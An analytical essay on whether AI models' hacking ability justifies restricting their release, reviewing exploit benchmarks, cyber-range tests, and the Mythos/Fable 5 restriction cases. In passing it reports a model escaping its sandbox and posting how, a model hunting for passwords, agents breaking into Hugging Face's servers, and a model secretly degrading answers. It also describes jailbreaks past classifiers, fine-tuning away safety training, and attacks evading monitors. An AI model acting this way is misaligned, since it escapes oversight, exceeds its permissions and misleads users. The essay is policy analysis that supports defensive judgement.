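# Is AI hacking ability reason enough to restrict a model's release, and do hacking harms differ in kind from existential risks?

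## The two questions and the terms they use

Large AI models that write code can also find security flaws in code and turn them into working attacks. Some developers therefore limit who may use their most capable models. The American company Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Other companies argue that such models should stay free to download, partly because people who defend computer systems need them too.

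The dispute raises two questions. The first is whether a model's ability to hack is enough on its own to justify restricting its release. The second is whether the harms of hacking differ in kind from harms that could end humanity or permanently cripple it. These questions are separate, because a harm short of catastrophe could still justify a restriction. Both use terms from computer security.

### Flaws, attacks and patches

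A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to make it do something its owner did not intend. For example, a web server might accept a message too long for the memory it has set aside, and the overflow might let the sender insert their own instructions. The engineering society IEEE notes that harm also requires an attacker able to exploit the flaw and a way to reach it. An exploit is the working code or procedure that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch is a change to the software that removes it.

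A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about, so no patch exists. Usage varies slightly. The US standards institute NIST's glossary entry *zero day attack* covers attacks on any previously unknown flaw, while Red Hat's *Explaining Security Lingo* applies the term to flaws that are public but still lack a patch. The narrower sense matters more for AI, because even an organisation that installs every patch the day it appears has no patch for a zero-day.

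Known flaws are also dangerous, because organisations take days or months to install patches and an attacker can compare the old code with the new to see what the maker fixed. For this reason, the coordination centre CERT/CC lists reducing the number of vulnerable installations as fast as possible as one goal of vulnerability response. A model that quickly writes exploits for known flaws could therefore do a great deal of harm without finding any new ones.

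Analysts divide an intrusion into stages, and the two best-known schemes, Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain and MITRE's ATT&CK, follow roughly the same course. Attackers targeting a hospital, for example, look for machines they can reach from the internet and work out what software each one runs. They get into one of them with an exploit, or with a password that an employee gave up in response to a deceptive email, which requires no software flaw. This initial access usually comes with few permissions, so they look for a second vulnerability or a stored administrator's password, then move from machine to machine until they reach the patient records and the backups. The damage comes last, when they copy the records, encrypt them for ransom or shut systems down. Defenders can stop an intrusion at any stage, so a model that finds flaws but cannot carry an intrusion through helps an attacker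 less than the phrase "can hack" suggests.

### Four forms of release

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. For hacking, four forms of access matter: internal use only, gated access for approved organisations, a public service with safeguards, and open weights. For example, a model that finds zero-days in common server software and writes exploits for them could pass through all four.

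While the developer keeps the model for internal use, the potential hackers are its own staff, anyone who steals the weights, and the model itself if it acts outside its instructions. An example of the last came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. The developer can stop staff and shut the model down, but a thief with the weights can get round many of the developer's controls. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security (2025)*, from Google DeepMind, therefore treats the security of the weights as a condition for the other protections to work.

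Gated access extends use of the model to employees of approved organisations, and to anyone who steals their login details. The developer can check who its customers are and keep records of what they ask. Shevlane named this arrangement structured access, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes its purpose as letting the developer enforce policies, monitor use and revoke access. GLM-5.3 was first released this way, to selected security partners.

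Anyone who opens an account with a public service can try to use the model for hacking. The safeguards against this are training that makes the model refuse, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring that leads to bans. Some attackers will get past them with a jailbreak, and the safeguards will also block some legitimate users. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) points out that a request for the best ways to break into a network may come from a criminal or from the network's own security team. The developer often cannot tell which. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, the guardrails on advanced closed models wrongly flagged its work as an attack and blocked it, so it turned to open-weight models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

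A developer can withdraw a hosted model, even a popular one. In 2026, a US government export-control directive led Anthropic to take its most advanced models offline for all customers, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. Withdrawing a model ends further use, but it does not repair systems that attackers have already damaged or erase exploits that users have already saved.

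Open weights remove that option. Anyone can download the files, including people the developer would never have approved, and run the model on machines the developer cannot monitor. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) places the critical boundary at the release of the weights, after which a developer can no longer update filters, revoke access, watch for abuse or switch the system off. Police can still arrest a hacker, and a hosting site can delete a copy, but neither step removes the copies on private drives.

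In 2024, Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM 2, realised that they had skipped a required test, and deleted it within hours. By then, several people had downloaded the model and posted it again elsewhere, 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. GLM-5.3 spread on a larger scale once Z.ai published the weights. By early September 2026, its Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, showed 410,074 downloads in a month. That figure counts downloads rather than people, but it is still far too many for anyone to track down and recall every copy.

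The built-in refusals can also be removed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai itself, reports that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training. Licence terms that forbid misuse are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence banned it.

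Hardware still limits who can run a published model. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary home computer. Tse and colleagues conclude that the largest open models are dangerous mainly in the hands of well-resourced attackers. But they also point out that a skilled team can strip the safeguards once and share the result with people who could not have done it themselves. Those people would still have to own or rent the hardware, though volunteers had posted 37 compressed versions of GLM-5.3 by early September.

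### What would make hacking ability a sufficient reason

A reason can count for or against an act without settling whether to do it. If a drug causes nausea, that is a reason not to take it, but a patient with a dangerous infection should probably take it anyway. Philosophers call such a reason *pro tanto*, "to that extent". Hardly anyone denies that hacking ability is a *pro tanto* reason to restrict a model. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, but even they conceded that open models carry "real and distinct risks", CBS News reported.

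The claim in dispute is stronger, namely that hacking ability is a sufficient reason for a restriction. This means that the harm from hacking alone justifies the restriction, even when weighed against all the restriction's drawbacks. Someone defending this claim can't rely on the danger that the same model could help make a biological weapon, or that AI systems might one day take over. Those arguments may be better, but they don't show that hacking is enough. Hacking ability is also not a sufficient reason to restrict a model that hacks no better than free tools.

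The argument for restriction then needs four premises.

1. The model gives attackers real uplift, meaning that they can do more with it than with the other tools available to them.
2. The harm they do with that uplift exceeds what defenders gain from the same model.
3. Restricting the model prevents that harm or delays it.
4. The costs of the restriction are smaller than the harm it avoids.

Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with a model than without it. Tse and colleagues observe that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with the tools people already have. A high score on a hacking test is therefore weak evidence for the first premise until someone shows what an attacker could have done without the model. But if each new model adds only a little to the last, every release can pass an uplift test while the total risk increases a lot.

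On the second premise, both camps accept that attackers and defenders can use the same tool. The companies behind the July letter argued that defenders facing attackers with advanced AI need comparable models. Zhang stresses that an attacker needs only one successful exploit, while a defender has to guard every way in. That explains why defence is hard, but not whether a new model makes it harder, since the model may help defenders close more holes than attackers can find. Settling the matter requires evidence about how quickly each side adopts the tools.

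The third premise depends on what rivals do. Z.ai published GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, a day after the US government restricted access to Anthropic's strongest models, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Withholding a model may then only delay the spread of hacking ability, and the value of that delay depends on how defenders use it.

The fourth covers costs outside security. Restriction takes useful tools from researchers and small firms, sends private data through a few companies' servers, and concentrates power in those companies. Anderljung and Hazell offer a way to do the weighing. They multiply two ratios:

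(harm from misuse ÷ value of legitimate use) × (share of misuse prevented ÷ share of use lost)

This simplifies their formula. Their prose inverts the second ratio, but only this version gives the intended answer. A result above 1 means that the restriction prevents more harm than the value it loses. In an invented example, a model would cause $2 billion of hacking damage a year and yield $10 billion of legitimate value. A gate that stops 60% of the damage and loses 5% of the value scores 0.2 × 12, or 2.4. Withholding the model might stop 70% of the damage, since some attackers would turn to other tools, but it loses all of the value and scores 0.14. The same hacking ability is reason enough for the gate but far from enough for withholding the model, so asking whether hacking justifies "restriction" makes little sense without saying which restriction.

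The formula fits hacking imperfectly because it treats use and misuse separately. When a defender uses the model to find and patch a flaw, that use also reduces what an attacker can do. A restriction that excludes too many defenders can therefore increase the damage it was meant to prevent.

A developer also cannot take back a model's weights after releasing them, but can release a closed model's weights later, so one who is unsure of the first two premises has some reason to wait. Tse and colleagues go further and hold that a lower level of ability should count as dangerous in a model with open weights than in a closed one. It is hard to know when to stop waiting. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning whom Zhang quotes, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A rule of waiting for proof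 of safety would probably turn into a permanent ban, which would also harm defenders.

### Why the second question is separate

None of the four premises mentions existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. They concern only whether the harm avoided outweighs the downsides of avoiding it. Anderljung and Hazell give everyday examples of societies limiting what people can do to prevent quite modest harms. Drones come with preset boundaries that make them hover in place, and internet providers block or slow sites used for piracy. They think it is usually better to punish misuse after the fact, and they reserve limits on capabilities for cases where later remedies fall short, the harm is large and a targeted restriction is available. Hacking could meet all of those conditions without killing anyone.

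A person can believe that hacking differs in kind from an existential threat and still favour restricting a model that hacks well. Someone else could think that hacking might contribute to a global catastrophe, yet oppose a particular restriction because they think it would not work.

The second question can change how much sacrifice to accept and when to act. The blogger Scott Alexander uses it this way in his Astral Codex Ten essay *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He expects criminals with open models to do billions of dollars of damage, and he expects governments to respond once they have. He thinks an AI takeover would come without a useful warning, so he would use scarce political effort to prepare for that and let the damage from hacking prompt a response. This argument about timing and strategy is compatible with hacking being a sufficient reason for restriction once the damage shows.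 It does depend on the late response working. A ban passed after the first serious attacks could keep newer models off the internet, but the weights that made those attacks possible would still be in circulation.

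## How well current models hack

The argument for restriction starts from the premise that the model gives attackers real uplift. In 2024 this was easy to doubt. The best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, recall that Google rated Big Sleep, its own AI bug-finder, no better than a fuzzer built for the same target. (A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes.)

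Those doubts are out of date. AISI tests models with "capture the flag" challenges, in which they must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level challenges. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. The dispute now is about which parts of an attack the models make easier, and how much of that help carries over to real targets.

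### Finding vulnerabilities

Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and gave Mythos Preview a short prompt to find a vulnerability. They then left it to read the code, run the program and test its guesses. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain bugs. A final copy judged whether each reported bug was real and worth attention.

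*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which stretches have arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported stretch was plausible, but not the start. An attacker could send a starting number so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed and the system treated the number as both too low and too high. OpenBSD then tried to write to a memory address that did not exist, and crashed. The thousand runs that found this bug and several dozen others cost less than $20,000.

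Outsiders could check little of this in April, because over 99% of the flaws had no patch and Anthropic would not describe them. Instead, it published cryptographic hashes of some reports, which are short codes that will let anyone confirm later that a report existed in April and has not changed since.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its programme for giving Mythos Preview to defenders, reports that by 22 May 2026 the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and Anthropic in a few cases, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real flaws and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. Anthropic extrapolated from these results to nearly 3,900 serious flaws in total. That may be too high, because its practice was to send the most severe-looking reports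 to reviewers first.

Agreement with the model's severity ratings has dropped as the judges have become more independent. In April, contractors hired by Anthropic chose the same rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports. Nearly five months after the launch, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at findings in Anthropic's public ledger that the software's maintainers had also rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers had given those ratings to 51.3%.

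Critics have put more weight on the small number of patches. In late May, Anthropic's dashboard showed patches for 97 of the 1,596 flaws the company had disclosed (quoted in Openwall, 2026). In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected to having to take the company's word. Garrity, whose employer sells vulnerability data, later counted 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 had reached the ledger. The ledger marked 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patches, which Garrity could not reconcile with the ledger.

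The lack of patches is weak evidence that the flaws are imaginary. Volunteers maintain much of this software, a serious bug takes them about two weeks to fix, and some of them asked Anthropic to slow down. The withdrawals are more worrying for Anthropic, because only 45% of resolved findings (those fixed, withdrawn or marked as duplicates) ended in a fix. That share will probably rise, since dismissing a bad report is quicker than repairing a real flaw. Mythos Preview has still clearly found a great many real vulnerabilities, though fewer severe ones than Anthropic's early figures implied.

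None of this shows uplift yet, because an attacker might have found the same flaws with an older model. The research organisation Epoch AI examined this problem in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that the number of high and critical vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos, and a search on that scale might have found many of the same flaws with earlier models.

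The sceptics' best example is curl, a code library for transferring data and one of the world's most heavily audited pieces of software. Its maintainers had already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then reported five flaws, but only one turned out to be a vulnerability, and its severity was low. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more than the earlier tools had. The start-up AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. I put less weight on this claim than on the curl result, because recognising a flaw that someone else has located is probably much easier than finding it in a large codebase.

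By contrast, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, though the comparison does not show how much effort went into each search. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview improved on them mainly by raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. The maintainers' ratings that Garrity later collected weaken the claim that it judges severity better.

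### Writing exploits

The evidence for uplift is much stronger for turning a flaw into an attack. A bug that crashes a browser is little use to a thief, who must control exactly what the bug overwrites in memory and then get past the browser's other defences. Carlini and colleagues tested whether models could do this with Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 had found and Mozilla had since patched. Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

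*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar jump on two academic benchmarks. ExploitBench uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome and Edge. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch, and automatic checks record how far its exploit gets, from triggering the bug to running any code the attacker likes. Mythos Preview reached the last stage on 21 of the 41 flaws. Only one other model reached it, on two flaws, with the help of proprietary software built around the model.

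ExploitGym covers 898 patched flaws in a wider range of programs and gives the model two hours for each. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 using the intended flaw, while Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15. Mythos Preview got in through a different flaw on another 69, which would be just as useful to a real attacker, bringing its total to 226.

Both benchmarks make hacking easier than it is in practice. They supply a flaw that someone has already found. ExploitGym's standard setup also switches off several common defences, and a full score on ExploitBench requires control of only a browser tab, not the whole computer. Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, although ExploitBench's creators checked the results.

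Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into a single score called the Cyber-ECI. Some benchmarks contain impossible tasks, so Epoch AI lowered their maximum scores. For example, ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of its flaws allow an attacker to run code at all, so Epoch AI set the maximum at 65%. Mythos Preview's 157 successes therefore count as about 27% of what was possible, rather than 17%. Epoch AI then fitted a straight line to the scores over time, starting from early 2025.

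Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The earlier trend would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November 2026 instead of April. The two intervals overlap, and the index includes some results that developers reported about their own models. But the jump is consistent with the Firefox experiment, and Epoch AI concluded that Anthropic's claims about exploit writing were more than hype.

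Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way to take over a remote machine overnight, and had a complete, working exploit by morning. If that is typical, the model gives novices an ability they would otherwise lack, which matters more for uplift than saving experts time. But this is an anecdote with no comparison group, and engineers at an AI company are not typical novices.

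Later models can do more. The security firm Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. For example, GPT-6 Astra found a zero-day in a widely used database system and wrote an exploit that ran its own code on the server. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category.

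Results on tasks without planted flaws are especially useful because a model's training data may include old vulnerabilities and their exploits. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on one benchmark but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The rebuilt version may also be harder for other reasons, so memory may not explain the whole drop.

### Carrying out a whole attack

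To test whole intrusions, AISI built "cyber ranges", simulated networks for models to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

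A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. The model also finished AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10, up from 2 of 10 in AISI's first results. The Decoder reported the earlier figure in *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. With only ten attempts each, the gap between three and six could easily be luck. It is more certain that two companies had models that could complete the attack.

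AISI also tracks progress with a "time horizon", the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. The first rate multiplies the time horizon by 2.8 in a year and the second by 5.9. Lyptus Research, using ten security professionals and a 50% success rate, estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

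Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both of AISI's trends, but it is hard to say by how much. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for those. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test is almost too easy to measure its ability. AISI also caps how much text a model can process on each task, which keeps results comparable over the years but understates what a well-funded attacker could do with the model.

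The ranges are easier than real networks. The model starts with access to the network, which a real attacker has to gain first. The ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended business networks once it has access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

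Monitoring could matter a lot in a long attack, because defenders get many chances to notice it. Suppose each of the 32 steps had a 2% chance of setting off an alarm that led defenders to stop the attack. An attacker who would otherwise always succeed would then succeed 52% of the time. With a 5% chance per step, that falls to 19%. These figures are only illustrative, because real alarms are not independent and a careful attacker would avoid steps likely to set them off.

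This only helps if the monitoring works. When AISI had models look for weaknesses in a copy of its own research platform, a basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of their activity. On Irregular's tests of evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, while the success rate on multi-stage attacks rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. Models' ability to break in seems to be improving faster than their ability to avoid detection.

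OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) nevertheless puts GPT-6 Astra at the company's "Critical" level, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Both findings can be true because a system can be well protected without being fully hardened, and most organisations probably meet neither standard. The July break-in at Hugging Face also shows that AI agents can get into a real company's systems, not just simulated ones.

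### What the models will do on request

A model's hacking skill helps an attacker only if the model complies with the attacker's requests. Saebo and colleagues released CyberDualEval in November 2026 to measure both willingness and skill. It contains 430 tasks built on existing vulnerabilities. Each task has three separate requests: find and explain a flaw, write a proof of concept that triggers it, and write an exploit that uses it to cause harm.

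Proofs of concept are hard to classify because defenders need them for testing but attackers can build on them. Three security experts therefore gave each one a "Task Weaponization Score" from 1 to 4, based on how close a correct answer would bring someone to a usable attack. A level 1 answer only triggers the bug, while a level 4 answer already does the damage or needs only trivial changes to do so. The main analysis counts levels 1 and 2 as safe, along with all requests to explain a flaw, and everything else as risky.

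Saebo and colleagues checked the scale by asking models to write exploits both with and without being given a proof of concept. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in 15 of 27 level-4 cases without one and in 26 of 27 with one. The experts gave the same score in only 52.5% of paired ratings, but they agreed on safe versus risky in 82.4%.

Five of the seven closed models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused every risky request. They also refused 28% to 62% of the safe requests. Filters run by the provider caused nearly all the closed models' refusals, so a score of zero on risky tasks is weak evidence of what the underlying model could do. The three open-weight models in the test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 and MiMo V2.6 Pro, hardly ever refused. They succeeded on 59% to 64% of the risky requests whose results Saebo and colleagues could verify.

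An attacker therefore gets more help on these tasks from a weaker open model than from a stronger closed one with its filters on. But the open models' success rates probably overstate how much these models add to what an attacker could already do. The flaws are already known, and 135 of the 430 tasks come from Exploit-DB, a public collection of exploits. For those, an attacker could download a working attack. A model's help matters more when no exploit is public, or when the public one needs adapting to a particular target.

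### What remains of the sceptics' case

Some sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks and that its public launch caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI replies that many of these comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both models were already close to the maximum score. Newer, harder tests show a clear gap between them. This gap is evidence against the two models being equal, but it doesn't explain why launching GPT-5.5, which could also complete a simulated network attack, caused no catastrophe. Safeguards may have helped, and attackers may need time to adopt new tools. Writing exploits may also never have been the main obstacle for most criminals, in which case a model could give them real help and still do limited damage.

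These tests compare models with one another, or with estimates of how long an expert would take. None compares human attackers who have the model with similar attackers who do not. An expert team might gain mostly speed, while a novice might gain a new ability but still fail at another stage of the intrusion. A trial in which experts and novices attacked the same target, some with the model and some without, would show far more about how much it helps attackers than another benchmark score would.

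The results of any such trial would also go out of date quickly, because uplift depends on what else attackers can use. In July 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A model as capable as Mythos Preview could therefore have given attackers a large advantage in April 2026 and a much smaller one by the end of the year.

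## Models withheld or limited because they can hack

Developers and governments acted without waiting for a careful trial of uplift. Between April and November 2026, two American companies and four Chinese ones held back or limited advanced models. The US government forced two models offline, and the Chinese government proposed export controls. The restrictions ranged from limits on who could log in to limits on what a model had learned, and hacking was not always the only reason for them.

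### GPT-2 as a precedent

Critics cite the precedent of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared that people would use it to write convincing fake news, not because of hacking. Some researchers called this a wise precaution and others a publicity stunt, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. In May OpenAI began a "staged release" of progressively larger versions. It published the full model that November, and the harm it had feared never appeared.

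This is weaker evidence of a false alarm than it seems, because nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, made a better criticism. She said the work was so easy to replicate that releasing it in stages did little good, though it might set a useful precedent. Her objection would apply to any model a rival can soon match, including one that can hack.

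After GPT-2, most of the industry stopped holding models back and instead tested each one, added safeguards and then released it. When Anthropic broke with this practice in 2026, it had better evidence than OpenAI had in 2019. OpenAI was predicting how people might misuse a model that wrote passable text at best, while Anthropic could point to flaws in software that people were already using.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

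On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic made this decision itself, because the Trump administration was then leaving such choices to developers. Its Project Glasswing instead gave the model to eleven founding partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to about 40 other organisations. They could use it only to find and fix flaws in important software. Once Anthropic's free credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short chunks of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

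Anthropic said it withheld the model because of its hacking ability. Its 244-page report also described other worrying behaviour. An early version broke out of a secured test environment, reached the internet and posted details of how it had done so on public websites. Another time, the model searched a computer's running processes for passwords. But Anthropic considered these risks manageable and called the final version its best-behaved model so far. Giving the model to some 50 organisations would have been an odd response if the company had mainly feared losing control of it, although large companies can supervise a model more closely than the public can. This is therefore the clearest case of a developer treating hacking ability as enough reason to keep a model from the public.

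At least one group got unauthorised access to Mythos early on through one of Anthropic's vendors, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. A few unauthorised users still pose a smaller risk than a public launch, and Anthropic could revoke their access.

Just Security wrote that the US administration was reportedly fighting Anthropic's plan to add another 70 organisations to the list. European governments had very little access and asked why a private American company was making decisions that affected their national security. The programme still grew to about 200 firms by June.

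Anthropic planned to try out new safeguards on a less dangerous model and then widely release models as capable as Mythos.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The wide release came on 9 June, when Anthropic launched one model under two names. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a few Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public, protected mainly by classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look like hacking.

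Anthropic doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attack would have to look very innocent to get through. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes the filters as almost certainly stricter than those on any other leading model.

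Fable 5's restrictions covered more than hacking. It passed some biology questions to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. At first it also gave deliberately worse answers, without notice, to people who wanted help training advanced AI models. After a backlash, Anthropic agreed to send those requests to Opus 4.8 openly.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the safeguards, and the US government learned of their report. On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer's access to both models the same day. Its other models stayed online. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI,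 describes this as the first time a government's intervention had suspended general access to a model.

#### The disputed jailbreak

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not explain its security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, which it said amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic also said the model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

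By 30 June Anthropic had reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. It added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit.

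If those results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers no uplift, whatever the model could do without safeguards. But Anthropic ran the comparison and had a lot of money at stake. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, which discloses that someone on its team sits on Amazon's board, describes the incident more seriously, saying that Amazon's researchers obtained information about how to conduct a cyberattack. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a demonstration exploit for a minor known flaw does contain information about how to conduct an attack, even if that information isn't very useful.

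A defender of the directive could argue that the amount of harm this jailbreak did didn't matter. If someone can get past the safeguards within three days, others may find a more harmful method, and without its filters Fable 5 could hack as well as Mythos 5. Anthropic itself thought that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, which would unlock a wide range of hacking tasks.

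Anthropic replied that testers, including the US government and AISI, had not found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing. It relied on several layers of protection, including monitoring to catch whatever got through, and kept customers' data for 30 days to help with the monitoring. It also argued that recalling models over a single narrow jailbreak would stop every leading developer from releasing new models. That seems right, since no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak. Officials could have answered that Fable 5 was a special case because jailbreaking it would unlock greater capabilities, but their letter had no specifics, so Anthropic had no such argument to respond to.

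#### The return and its conditions

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote that Anthropic could release it to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The group included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Releasing Mythos 5 first makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model, because they could vet a hundred organisations but not the whole public.

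It is less clear what Anthropic had to do in return. Wingrove and Metz could not establish which steps had satisfied the government over Mythos 5. For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and *Fable’s Return and Fallout* treats the extra safeguards as part of the agreement. Anthropic also made several commitments:

- Government testers will get early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and their safeguards before release.
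- Anthropic will tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary security standard.

In a follow-up post, Anthropic said Fable 5's classifiers should block all requests to write malware, sabotage physical equipment or hide from security software. They should also block requests for help with penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and exploit writing. Security professionals do both every day, but Anthropic does not yet have good enough controls to limit such help to people it trusts.

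Fable 5 may look for vulnerabilities that widely available models can already find, but it should refuse to look for those that only a model of its own ability could find. The classifiers still block many of the permitted requests as a precaution.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which runs from 0 to 4, follows the same logic. Raters first assess how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with tools already available. If the jailbreak adds nothing, they rate it 0. Otherwise the rating also depends on how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with, how much work an attacker must still do, and how easily attackers could learn the technique.

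Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have received a high rating, but it would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. If regulators applied this reasoning to whole models, hacking ability would justify a restriction only while it exceeded what attackers could get elsewhere, and the restriction should loosen as rivals caught up.

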